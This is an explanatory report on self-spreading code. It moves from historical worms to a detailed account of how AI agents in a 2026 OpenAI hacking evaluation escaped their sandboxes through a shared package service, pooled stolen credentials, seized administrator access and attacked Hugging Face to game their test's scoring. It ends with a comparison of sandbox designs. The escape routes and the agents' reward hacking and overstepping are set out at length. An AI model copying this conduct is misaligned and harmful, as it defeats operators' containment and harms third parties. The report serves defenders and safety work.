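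Defenders understood parts of the worm quickly. It reached a gateway machine at Berkeley at 22:04 Eastern time, and by 23:40 staff there had identified two of the ways it broke in. They sent out a first patch before 06:00 the next morning. But the patch fixed only one flaw, and that afternoon staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected patched machines. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that the patch was not enough, but had not publicised the problem. A team at MIT finished reconstructing the source code about 36 hours after the worm's release.

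Many sites disconnected from the internet to protect themselves. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that this worked in the short run but impeded communication about repairs. A warning that Spafford emailed at 08:18 on 3 November took until 21:00 to reach the University of Maryland. Earlier, at 03:34, Andy Sudduth at Harvard had anonymously posted brief instructions for stopping the worm after Morris phoned him. According to Seeley, the message waited almost two days at a mail gateway that its operators had shut down to fight the worm. Spafford gives the delay as well over 24 hours and blames overloaded machines and networks. On either account, some of the best early advice arrived when most sites no longer needed it.

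Cleaning one machine at a time was also futile while its neighbours were infected. At the University of Utah, an administrator killed the copies on the computer science department's main machine, but 21 minutes later reinfection had drastically slowed it again. Patches and blocked services eventually ended the outbreak, and Unix experts who already knew each other did much of the coordination. Most sites were clean by the evening of 4 November, although the last recorded infection attempts came in early December. Some sites stayed disconnected for more than three weeks because they doubted their own security.

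Nobody knows how many machines the Morris worm infected. The usual estimate is 6,000, which GAO traced to press reports. Someone at MIT had estimated that 10% of the machines there were infected, and others reportedly applied that percentage to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. But MIT may have had an unusually high share of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who asked users over the internet estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5% of machines fits that range, while *The Morris Worm* (Orman, 2003) gives at least one computer in 20, which would be 3,000 or more. Cost estimates vary even more. The Harvard researcher's range was $100,000 to $10 million, whereas *Viruses Epidemic Here* gives $96 million, but it also gives the wrong year and puts the number of infected machines at 6,200.

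### Blaster and the worm sent to remove it

On 16 July 2003, Microsoft published a patch for the flaw that the Blaster worm later exploited. Blaster appeared on 11 August. It initially doubled about every nine minutes and infected more than 100,000 Windows machines within a week. Within eight hours, the number of active infected machines had begun to fall as people patched them, disconnected them or blocked the worm's traffic. The number halved roughly every 12 hours for about four days.

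Public knowledge of the flaw didn't always help companies recognise the worm. ACM Queue published an account of one company where more than 100 payment systems had stopped working. Four hours after the first calls, its developers were still looking for the fault in their own application when a member of the security team joined them and told them about a worm.

On 18 August, someone released Welchia, a worm that entered machines through the flaw Blaster used, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. It also restarted computers without permission, and its search for more machines congested networks, disrupting Air Canada's check-in and the US Navy's intranet. Using one worm to fight another predictably causes congestion, because the second worm has to search just as aggressively to catch up with a fast one, and each machine it repairs becomes another source of traffic. Blaster was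 already declining when Welchia arrived, so the benefit was probably small.

The rapid decline didn't last. If the number of active machines had kept halving every 12 hours, fewer than one in 250 would have remained after four days. A year later, researchers still saw up to 500 infected addresses an hour, compared with almost 15,000 at the peak. Most of these were probably infected after the first outbreak. When the researchers grouped addresses into blocks of 256, to allow for machines whose addresses had changed, 73% of the blocks with infections in 2004 had not appeared in the 2003 data. The worm was infecting new machines while people cleaned old ones, much as the SIS model predicts.

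Microsoft released a removal tool in January 2004 and reported that it had helped to clean eight million computers, but the researchers' counts barely changed that month. According to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*, Microsoft was still removing hundreds of copies a day in 2005. The company saw few infections on machines with a major Windows update that turned on an improved firewall by default. People who install updates may also be more careful in other ways, but a firewall that is on by default protects even owners who do nothing.

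### Conficker and the limits of blocking

Conficker began to spread on the evening of 20 November 2008, about four weeks after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used. One research institute's monitoring system recorded about 3,000 infected computers probing it per hour until 6 pm that day and 115,000 per hour by 9 am the next. The number doubled every three hours or slightly less, and Conficker itself probably spread faster than that, because many of the initial 3,000 computers were infected with older worms. Around 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

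The worm's author designed it to receive instructions remotely. Each day, every infected computer generated the same new list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them, so the author could take control by registering just one. Researchers worked out how the worm generated the list, then predicted future names and registered them first. They pointed those names at their own servers, called sinkholes, which gave the worm no instructions and recorded the addresses of infected machines.

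At first, individual researchers registered the domains by hand and paid for them themselves. Large-scale coordination began only at the end of January 2009, about ten weeks after the worm appeared, when Microsoft, security companies, academics and the organisations that manage domain names formed the Conficker Working Group. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security, draws on interviews with 15 members, who could also comment on the draft. Because the review is largely the members' own assessment of the group, its criticisms deserve more weight than its praise.

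Members thought their greatest success was keeping the author from controlling the infected machines. This required near-perfect work. The worm generated 250 domain names a day, so the group had to block about 91,000 a year, and missing one in 10,000 would have left nine available to the author. In March 2009, the group missed two or three names (the Rendon Group gives both figures), and some machines received a new version of the worm. Others had already updated before those errors. The new version generated 50,000 names a day across more than 100 national and other top-level domains, and it let infected machines pass updates directly to each other.

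The group recruited most of the national registries within weeks, but in April the worm's author used the direct connections to install software that sold fake virus protection. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports that close to a million people bought it. It is therefore too generous to say that the group kept the author from controlling the machines, although the group may have prevented much worse.

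While blocking the domains, the group shut down a few legitimate websites by mistake and restored them when the owners complained. The Rendon Group acknowledges that some people might question the members' authority to take down websites without regulatory oversight, though it considers the takedowns essential. The work also exhausted volunteers, many of whom had other full-time jobs. Some national registries later refused to keep blocking names for the new version.

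None of this removed Conficker or stopped it from spreading. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was infecting 50,000 machines a day, including reinfections. Some members of the group called the clean-up an "absolute failure", and at least five million computers remained infected about a year after the outbreak. The worm disabled updates and blocked access to security websites, which made infected machines hard to repair. A single USB drive could reinfect a network that a company had already cleaned. Many people with counterfeit copies of Windows were also unable or reluctant to install updates.

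Asghari and colleagues used almost six years of sinkhole records to measure how quickly the infections disappeared. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 37% a year, halving about every 18 months. Clean-up seemed even slower than the replacement of Windows XP computers, so much of the decline may have come from people buying new machines.

Some countries had set up national centres to notify and help infected users, but Asghari and colleagues found that these had no visible effect on Conficker. This isn't a clean test of the idea, because the German centre opened only in 2010, and its staff said that much of the country's response to Conficker had come earlier. Internet providers may also have seen little reason to contact customers about a worm that no longer received instructions, even though the infected machines still had weak security and some also carried newer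 malware.

### Mirai and devices that nobody maintains

Mirai spread in 2016 among internet-connected cameras, video recorders and home routers. It logged in with factory-set passwords, so it did not need a software flaw. At its peak, it had infected about 600,000 devices, which its operators used to flood websites and other services with traffic. In October, one of these floods overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made many well-known sites unreachable for hours.

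The worm was easy to understand because its authors published the source code at the end of September, two months after it appeared. This also helped other people start their own versions, which continued to spread after the original authors pleaded guilty in 2017. Growth had slowed well before the guilty pleas, probably because the worms were competing for a limited number of devices with known passwords.

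Restarting a device removed Mirai, which existed only in memory. But the password was still the same and thousands of other infected devices were searching for targets, so the worm could return within minutes. To prevent reinfection, the owner had to change the password or block connections from the internet before putting the device back online. Many owners did not know their device was infected, and some models did not allow them to change the password or had no update to install.

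In November 2016, an attack by a new version of Mirai left about 900,000 Deutsche Telekom customers with faulty internet connections. The company prepared new router software and told customers to switch their routers off and on again to download it. Customers had to do very little because one company was responsible for the routers and could update them.

More recent evidence suggests that such worms can keep spreading after people stop running them. In late 2023, an update disabled many of the devices infected by Mozi, another network of hijacked household equipment, and observers widely described this as a complete takedown. More than two years later, although nobody was maintaining the network, the remaining devices were still communicating and spreading the malware.

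### What carries over to code written by an agent

The Morris worm is the closest precedent for an agent that writes self-propagating code while trying to do something else. The limit on copies was part of the worm's own code, and it failed. An agent might similarly write a script meant to run only once on each machine. An operator shouldn't count the script's own check as containment, but can have the operating system cap the number of processes an account may run. The cap would hold even if the check failed, as long as the script could not change the cap.

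Morris also knew what the program did, and within hours he told a friend how to stop it. An agent's session may have ended by the time anyone notices its code, and a new session may have no information about it. Even if the agent is still running, its account may be incomplete. But an operator who keeps full session records may have the original source code immediately, whereas the teams in 1988 spent a day and a half reconstructing the worm's. Staff need to be able to reach those records with the network disconnected. They also need offline access to repair instructions and tools, which the sites that cut themselves off in 1988 lacked.

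Clean-up was much slower than spread in every outbreak with good measurements. Blaster initially doubled every nine minutes, and the number of active infected machines took 80 times as long to halve, even during the best days of the response. For Conficker, the ratio was more than 4,000. This gap is a reason to stop the spread before starting repairs. It is also a reason not to send a second program, or a group of agents, to hunt for copies across a network, because a mistake in the hunter could spread as quickly as the original problem. Ordinary management software can make the same repairs from one place at a controlled pace.

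Blaster and Conficker were slow to clean up mostly because the infected machines belonged to millions of separate owners, many of whom didn't know or care that their machines were infected. A company whose agent has released code on its own network may own every affected machine. If so, it can disconnect them all, rebuild them together and replace their passwords without persuading anyone, much as SRI, a research institute, shut down more than 120 machines at noon on the second day of the Morris worm. This works only for machines that the company knows about and can rebuild, and a forgotten camera could reinfect the rest when they reconnect. If the code has reached other people's machines, the company must rely on their owners to clean them up, as the Conficker Working Group did, but with less help than the group had.

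The working group's main technique would often be useless against such code, because a plain script may never fetch instructions. Defenders can limit a worm that has to query a language model by cutting off its access to the model. The copies in the main Toronto experiment all depended on a shared pool of processors, so cutting them off from it would have stopped them from generating new attacks. If an agent's code relies on a commercial model, the provider can cut off access by revoking the credential the code uses.

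Conficker's author also responded to the defenders by releasing new versions. A script left behind by a finished agent cannot do this, but an agent that is still running might rewrite the script or restart it, as the agents in Anthropic's turf war did when rivals stopped their programs. The operator therefore needs to halt the agent before removing its code.

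## How agents got out of OpenAI's test environment in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI got out of a test environment meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for ways to cheat on the test, and nobody had told them to attack anyone outside it. About 1,200 agents traded messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

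Two investigations cover most of what happened. OpenAI published a technical report on its own controls. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did up to 13 July from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 session transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a safety research group. They had to rely on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, so their counts are approximate. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in the attack, although about 95% of the agents involved ran on the other, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

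OpenAI gives these main dates:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note for other agents on a shared package service |
| 26 May | Agents use the service to reach the internet |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the service |
| 27 June | A port sweep (probing machines for open services) sets off an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
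| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the service offline and starts to rebuild it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and open a new message channel |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 19 July | An alert leads responders to start stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI blocks the evaluation completely and links it to the Hugging Face attack |
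| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

### Why the agents tried to get out

In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must build a working attack that uses the flaw. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. Time probably explains part of the gap, because an agent that solves its task can stop, and OpenAI found that agents with more room to reason were more likely to join the board. The test's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the tasks were impossible in the intended way. That is more than the 22% that no model had solved, so models may have solved some of the others in unintended ways.

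OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and training sometimes rewarded persistence when it should not have. One agent had to give a social media post a particular update time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that it had far more control over the machine than it should have, used that control to change the time, and got the reward. This kind of probing became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

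Hugging Face believes that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to a summary of its findings quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Within hours of opening the July board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer code for any task, but they believed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed with the codes they already had.

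### Separate sandboxes with a shared package service

Each agent ran in its own container, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. The agents needed to install software, so OpenAI let the containers download packages from Artifactory, a commercial product it hosted on its own network. This was meant to reduce contact with the public internet, but it also gave agents that were supposed to be separate a place to leave things for one another.

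The first note came from an agent that needed a protein database file for its task but could not open it. It reasoned that an agent in another environment might have the file, and asked for it. Other agents found notes like this the next day and began leaving their own. None of them had to break in. Wijk and colleagues understand that the product is not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and that permission to install packages was enough to send messages on the July board.

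OpenAI's rebuild of the service on 5 and 6 July removed the old messages and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. The day after the evaluations resumed, agents found another way to leave messages. The research model had been in training while the earlier board was running, and OpenAI later found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels, a behavior that rebuilding the service could not undo.

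The sandboxes also failed to contain the code. On 9 July, two agents independently gained full control of the virtual machine around their containers. On 19 July, others broke out of one of the package service's own containers through a recently published flaw in the core of the operating system. Prompt patching might have prevented this breakout. Guan and colleagues were fairly confident that their laboratory worm would stay contained, because it could not find zero-days. OpenAI's agents found at least four in the package service between 26 June and 13 July, so anyone testing a current model should assume that it can find them.

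OpenAI first responded to the July attack by blocking access to the package service from its research environment, and later removed the service. It now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in virtual machines that restrict access to the host, and is isolating, restricting or replacing the services those machines can still reach.

### One credential shared by many workloads

Many research workloads used the same credential to download packages. It was meant to grant few rights, and in May the agents used it to run their message board without gaining any further rights. On 26 June, agents found a flaw that let them exchange it for a credential with administrator rights. Because the workloads shared the original credential, any agent that learned of the flaw could exploit it.

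The agents then created their own administrator accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the service. By then, revoking the original credential would have left the accounts and add-ons in place. The agents kept this access until 4 July, when their activity overloaded the service.

During the rebuild, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, and blocked the vulnerable part of the service. These repairs were sensible but too narrow, because the new service still answered some requests from users who had not logged in, and the flaws that agents found next did not depend on the old credential.

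Sharing was also a problem because the agents pooled the credentials they found. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Similarly, passwords found by one copy of the Toronto worm became available to every other copy.

### Blocked internet access with an indirect path

OpenAI's network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet after taking control of its virtual machine on 9 July. But the package service could fetch material from outside, and agents found ways to make it fetch things other than packages. Controls on outgoing traffic therefore have to account for everything a permitted service can reach, as well as what the agent can reach directly.

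According to Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, a study by outside researchers based on public evidence, the agents' indirect access at first let them read web pages but not submit anything. The agents got around this by finding other online services that would act for them.

OpenAI had also given some workloads approved web access through a separate, centrally controlled service. In May, agents used this service and exposed user credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but here too, approved access let agents do more than OpenAI had planned.

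The rebuilt package service went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Several attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. The first success that OpenAI confirmed came at 00:06 on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the service went online and within a day or so of the evaluations resuming.

OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another service. Some can use a store of saved web content, but only for specific purposes. Two independent layers of network controls enforce these limits, and further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload from changing its own boundaries. OpenAI added the further controls because agents changed its cloud settings on 19 July in a way that may have exposed part of its internal systems to the internet.

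### Alerts that did not lead to a stop

OpenAI's monitoring worked better than the decisions that followed. Around 26 May, a team inside the company saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, responders traced the port sweep to ExploitGym and realised that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. OpenAI does not explain why the on-call staff thought the evaluation could continue. It may be because activity resembling an attack is normal during a hacking test.

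On 5 July, responders found that the agents had administrator-level control of the service. They fixed the flaw and reported it to the product's maker, but the leaders of the incident response still did not understand why the message board mattered. Fixing the flaw did not make it safe to restart the tests with the same service, because the flaw was only part of the problem.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, eleven and a half days after the agents regained internet access. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of an underlying server and created another administrator account.

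OpenAI's most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This rule addresses the mistake made in June by making a pause the default when teams are uncertain. OpenAI is also building tools to halt evaluations across the company.

OpenAI also says its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is plausible, although a monitor is easier to build for an attack that has already happened. Better detection alone would not have helped in June, when responders had already found the message board.

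Shutting down the model took several more days, partly because OpenAI didn't know everywhere it was running. By 23 July, OpenAI's teams had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were off, but the company later found another version in use and shut it down on 29 July.

### Hugging Face's controls and the restarting workloads

Hugging Face automatically processes datasets that its users upload. On 11 July, agents uploaded a dataset that exposed a processing worker's credentials, and about 12 hours later they were running their own commands on a worker. Less than 13 hours after that, they had administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines managed together. They eventually ran code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

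The processing workers should not have been able to obtain credentials with such broad access. InfoQ's *Swarm of OpenAI Agents Exploit Artifactory Zero-Day to Escape Sandbox* (2026) reports that one stolen bundle contained 136 production keys. In the summary that Schneier on Security quotes, Hugging Face acknowledges that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently related to the test, so InfoQ's statement that customer data remained untouched is slightly too strong.

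Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the company's AI-assisted monitoring with detecting the attack. Most of the attack took place over a weekend. Activity peaked on Saturday 11 July, according to Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an interactive replay of 17,613 recorded actions. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

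It also closed the routes the agents had used to run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and tightened the rules on which workloads its clusters accept. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack code. The staff ran an open-weight model on their own machines instead, and the company advises other defenders to have one ready.

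The tighter rules probably relate to the part of the incident closest to self-propagating code. According to InfoQ's summary of Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the agents exploited missing rules about new workloads to deploy a "self-respawning pod fleet" across 11 machines. Kubernetes, the cluster software, runs containers in units called pods.

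InfoQ does not explain how the pods restarted. Kubernetes can automatically replace pods that stop, so the agents may have relied on this feature instead of writing their own restart code. If so, Kubernetes would have kept replacing deleted pods until defenders also removed the setting that kept them running. OpenAI describes agents creating individual pods but does not mention a fleet of them. Neither InfoQ nor OpenAI suggests that the pods found new machines and copied themselves there.

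Hugging Face also describes the agents' command channel as "self-migrating". The channel ran on public services, so shutting down one service might not have cut the agents off from their programs.

### How a different model regained access

On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package service used to sign credentials. Anyone with the key could create credentials that the service would accept as genuine. The agents left encrypted key material, the means to decrypt it, and code for using it in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read without logging in.

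Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found this material during a separate evaluation and used it to become administrators again. They did not need a program that was still running or contact with the agents that had stolen the key. Removing the first model would not have prevented this, and neither would deleting every unauthorised account, because the key could create new credentials. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts on 20 July, but it also had to replace the key to end this kind of access.

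*The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) describes, in dramatic terms, three successive groups of agents at OpenAI, each formed from what was left of the one before. The two recoveries probably had different causes. After the rebuild in July, the agents had to create a new message board, and what they had learned in training probably helped them. The group on 19 July recovered because of files and a key that still worked.

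Short-lived environments did not solve the problem either. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage* reports that when one disappeared, the agent rebuilt its tools in the next. An agent can do this if it can still reach its notes, credentials or code.

Some attack code remained outside both companies' systems. In September, Swarm traces recovered more than 80,000 pieces of it from public links that had stayed online for over two months. Hugging Face had known that agents used such links but not about this collection. It had already revoked the credentials in the recovered code, so every copy of them was useless. Revoking credentials is much more reliable than trying to find and delete every copy.

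### What spread between the agents

Unlike a classic worm, the agents mostly spread knowledge, credentials and access. Neither investigation reports that they copied their own model to new machines. OpenAI launched the agents itself, and more joined the board after it launched additional batches on 10 and 11 July.

When another agent reproduced the first successful method of attacking Hugging Face and posted it on the message board, hundreds of agents left other projects to use it. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90% quickly joined in. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but reasoned that it would help the group.

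The agents also organised themselves to some extent. One became a coordinator and, while active, sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Some agents risked ruining their own task to produce information for others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. The same model would probably have been less dangerous without the board.

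Some of the agents' programs could run without an agent directing each step. Agents installed a small program on Hugging Face's workers, and it repeatedly collected new commands and returned the results. Other agents set up programs that sent information to the board after the agent's run had ended. Neither investigation reports that these programs selected new targets automatically, so a defender could contain them by rebuilding the machines and cutting off the channels they used.

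The attack also weakened before Hugging Face stopped it. A large share of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator that Wijk and colleagues identified. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, so there is no good reason to credit any of the controls or to expect another group of agents to stop at such a convenient time.

### OpenAI's safeguards and its critics

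OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led agents away from their goals. It also has encouraging evidence about its commercial products. The test was meant to measure a model's full hacking ability, so OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The agents also lacked the instructions and action reviews that OpenAI uses in its products.

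After the attack, OpenAI built a new evaluation of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The company found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model has the instructions and harness used in OpenAI's products. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session OpenAI checked.

These results are preliminary, and OpenAI gives neither the underlying rates nor the number of trials. It says in one place that the harness was ChatGPT's and in another that it belonged to Codex, its coding agent. It also doesn't say whether the agents in the new evaluation could communicate, which could make a large difference. For example, if 3% of 20,000 agents would attack infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would leave six, and if they had a message board, one of them could pass a working method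 to all the others.

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour mainly to reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing the task as intended. It calls this a long-standing problem in the field. Some critics consider the incident much less ordinary. Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis, and asks why OpenAI, unlike Morris, is not facing charges under US computer crime law. Patel considers the agents' takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. The outside investigators did not examine that takeover, so most of what is known about it comes from OpenAI.

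OpenAI's findings also make it doubtful that the incident was an "outlier". In May, agents with impossible tasks were leaving messages for one another in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. OpenAI acknowledges that it is difficult to ensure every training problem can be solved as intended. The same combination could therefore recur at any developer that trains persistent agents at scale and lets them share a service.

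In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) takes almost the opposite view from Patel. Horatau sees an ordinary isolation failure, in which OpenAI let every agent reach one shared component with network access and did not plan for the sandbox to fail. This explanation of how the agents got out is hard to dispute, but Horatau says less about how quickly they did it. A poorly isolated service can go unnoticed for years if nobody seriously attacks it, but the agents found a way through the rebuilt one in less than two days.

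## Isolating the code an agent runs

OpenAI responded to the July breakouts partly by moving high-risk code into virtual machines that restrict access to the host, the computer the sandbox runs on. How well any sandbox contains code depends largely on how much of the host that code can reach.

The kernel, the core of the operating system, is usually the part that matters most because it controls files, memory and devices. Programs request access to these through system calls, and a flaw in how the kernel handles a call can give a program control of the whole machine. Stronger sandboxes put a layer between the untrusted code and the host's kernel.

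### From a process sandbox to a separate machine

| Sandbox | Shares with the host | An escape exposes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process sandbox | Kernel, installed software, often many readable files | The user's files and logins, and possibly the whole machine | Someone has to write and update the rules |
| Container | Kernel | The host and every other container on it | Building an image; a short start-up |
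| Container with gVisor | Kernel, through far fewer system calls | The same as for a container | Slower file access; some software fails |
| Small virtual machine | Processor, hypervisor, a few virtual devices | The host and its other virtual machines | A fraction of a second to start; memory for a second kernel |
| Full virtual machine | Processor, hypervisor, many virtual devices | The same as for a small virtual machine | A full boot; more memory |
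| Separate hardware | Only the network and any shared storage | Whatever that machine can reach | A whole computer, which is slow to rebuild |

A process sandbox is a set of operating-system rules about which files and connections a program may use. It adds very little delay. *Sandlock* (2026) describes one for Linux that is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, and argues that containers and virtual machines are excessive for a Python script that runs for 50 milliseconds. A list of forbidden commands is much weaker than a process sandbox. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) describes a study of 1,709 such lists that found between 69.0% and 98.6% of them fragile, depending on the kind of workaround.

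A container gives a program its own view of the files, processes and network. Containers share the host's kernel, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that a kernel bug therefore affects all of them. The software that starts containers can also fail. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw that let a specially built container reach the host's files.

gVisor is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program and handles most of a container's system calls itself. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) rates it below a container inside its own small virtual machine, because the host still handles some of the calls. *Caging the Agents* (2026), about agents in healthcare, found that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection and 20–40% to sequential file reads. That hardly matters when the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer,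 but it would matter more to an agent that compiles large programs, and some build tools depend on details of system calls that gVisor does not reproduce exactly.

Code that takes over a virtual machine's kernel still has to get through the hypervisor. Firecracker, which Amazon's cloud uses to run customers' code, provides only a few virtual devices and boots in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough for *Tracekit Box* to give every job a new machine. A full virtual machine imitates more of a real computer, which makes it more convenient but also gives an attacker more code to attack.

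For this reason the order in the table is only approximate. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), a security engineer told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to escape from an ordinary full virtual machine. The engineer counted three escapes, although the first crashed the host before the agent gained access to it. The first two used flaws that already had public fixes. The engineer then rebuilt the virtualisation software from the latest source, and the third escape used several zero-days. The agent also crashed the host from inside Firecracker but did not escape.

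This was one engineer's test on one computer, and the agent started outside the virtual machine, where it could study the host's software. An agent that started inside would know less about it. But the result shows that a virtual machine alone can't be relied on to contain a model with strong hacking skills.

Code that an agent runs on a dedicated computer doesn't share a kernel or hypervisor with other workloads. If the code takes complete control of that computer, however, it can still attack everything the computer can connect to, so separate hardware does little to stop a worm unless the network is also segmented.

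The ranking is based mostly on how the designs work, because researchers have rarely compared them directly. Rashidi found that papers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never compare the designs on the same benchmark. *SideKernel* (2026) proposes small virtual machines for coding agents on Macs but leaves open how they compare with Apple's process sandbox, because the answer depends on which attacks are considered.

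### Three products, three sandboxes

In May 2026, Anthropic described how it contains Claude in three products. The web chat product runs code in a throwaway container that uses gVisor. None of this code runs on the user's computer, so the security work for that product was mostly to protect Anthropic's own servers and keep customers isolated from one another.

Claude Code works on the user's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and the more they saw, the less attention they paid to each. The company then added a process sandbox that lets the agent write inside the project folder and blocks the network by default. This reduced permission prompts by 84%. With fewer prompts, users should find it easier to take each one seriously, though the company gives no approval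 rate for those that remain.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way may be a better use of a person's attention, but it requires them to notice when something is going wrong, which is difficult with one agent writing complicated commands and harder with several.

Claude Code can also replace the user's approval with an automatic review by another model, which stops about 83% of overeager actions and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. Because the review misses some overeager actions, Anthropic recommends using it inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one. Going without a sandbox is more convenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

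The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers, who mostly cannot judge whether a shell command is safe. It uses a full virtual machine that can access only the folder the user selects and Claude's own settings folder. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, and a persuasive prompt or a tired user can cause it to exempt one. The original version of Cowork had no component that could exempt a command.

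That version ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside, leaving inside only the code that the agent runs. The company considers the loss of security minimal. That seems right for code the agent writes, because the virtual machine still limits that code's files and network access. Anthropic also moved local add-on tools outside, where they run like any other program the user has installed. An operator assessing Cowork should therefore check what the add-ons can do, as well as the virtual machine.

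### Why the custom parts failed

The parts that Anthropic built itself failed in two of the products. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run code before the user agreed to trust the project. Cowork's network filter let data leave through an approved domain.

The company says hypervisors and gVisor have a better record than its own components because they, unlike those components, had survived years of attacks by well-funded adversaries. The two kinds of software also do different jobs. A hypervisor enforces the same boundary for every customer, while the custom code had to decide whom or what to trust, and when, in one particular product. The Claude Code flaws occurred because the program read the project's settings before asking the user about trust. The fix in each case was to wait for the user's answer.

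The good record of mature software is limited reassurance, because the virtual machine in Trail of Bits' test was mature too. Years of attacks remove the flaws that people look for, but a capable model can look in many more places. Attackers may also have left the strong layers alone because the custom parts were easier to attack. A small isolation layer that gets updates quickly is therefore a better choice than one that is merely old. The engineer's own system was a stable Linux release that received some fixes late, and the agent exploited that delay.

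Misconfiguration defeats good isolation software just as effectively. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. It has since moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation and uses unreleased models to look for ways out. It advises outside testers to run the same search before each evaluation, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

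### Limits for code that copies itself

Ordinary sandbox settings may let code make unlimited copies of itself inside the sandbox. A cap on the number of processes stops this quickly. A script that doubles its copies every second would reach a cap of 200 in about eight seconds, and every further attempt to copy itself would fail. The cap has to cover the whole sandbox, because a per-process limit would apply separately to each new copy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar caps on processor time and memory. These also keep a runaway script from starving other work on the host of resources, which it could do without escaping the sandbox.

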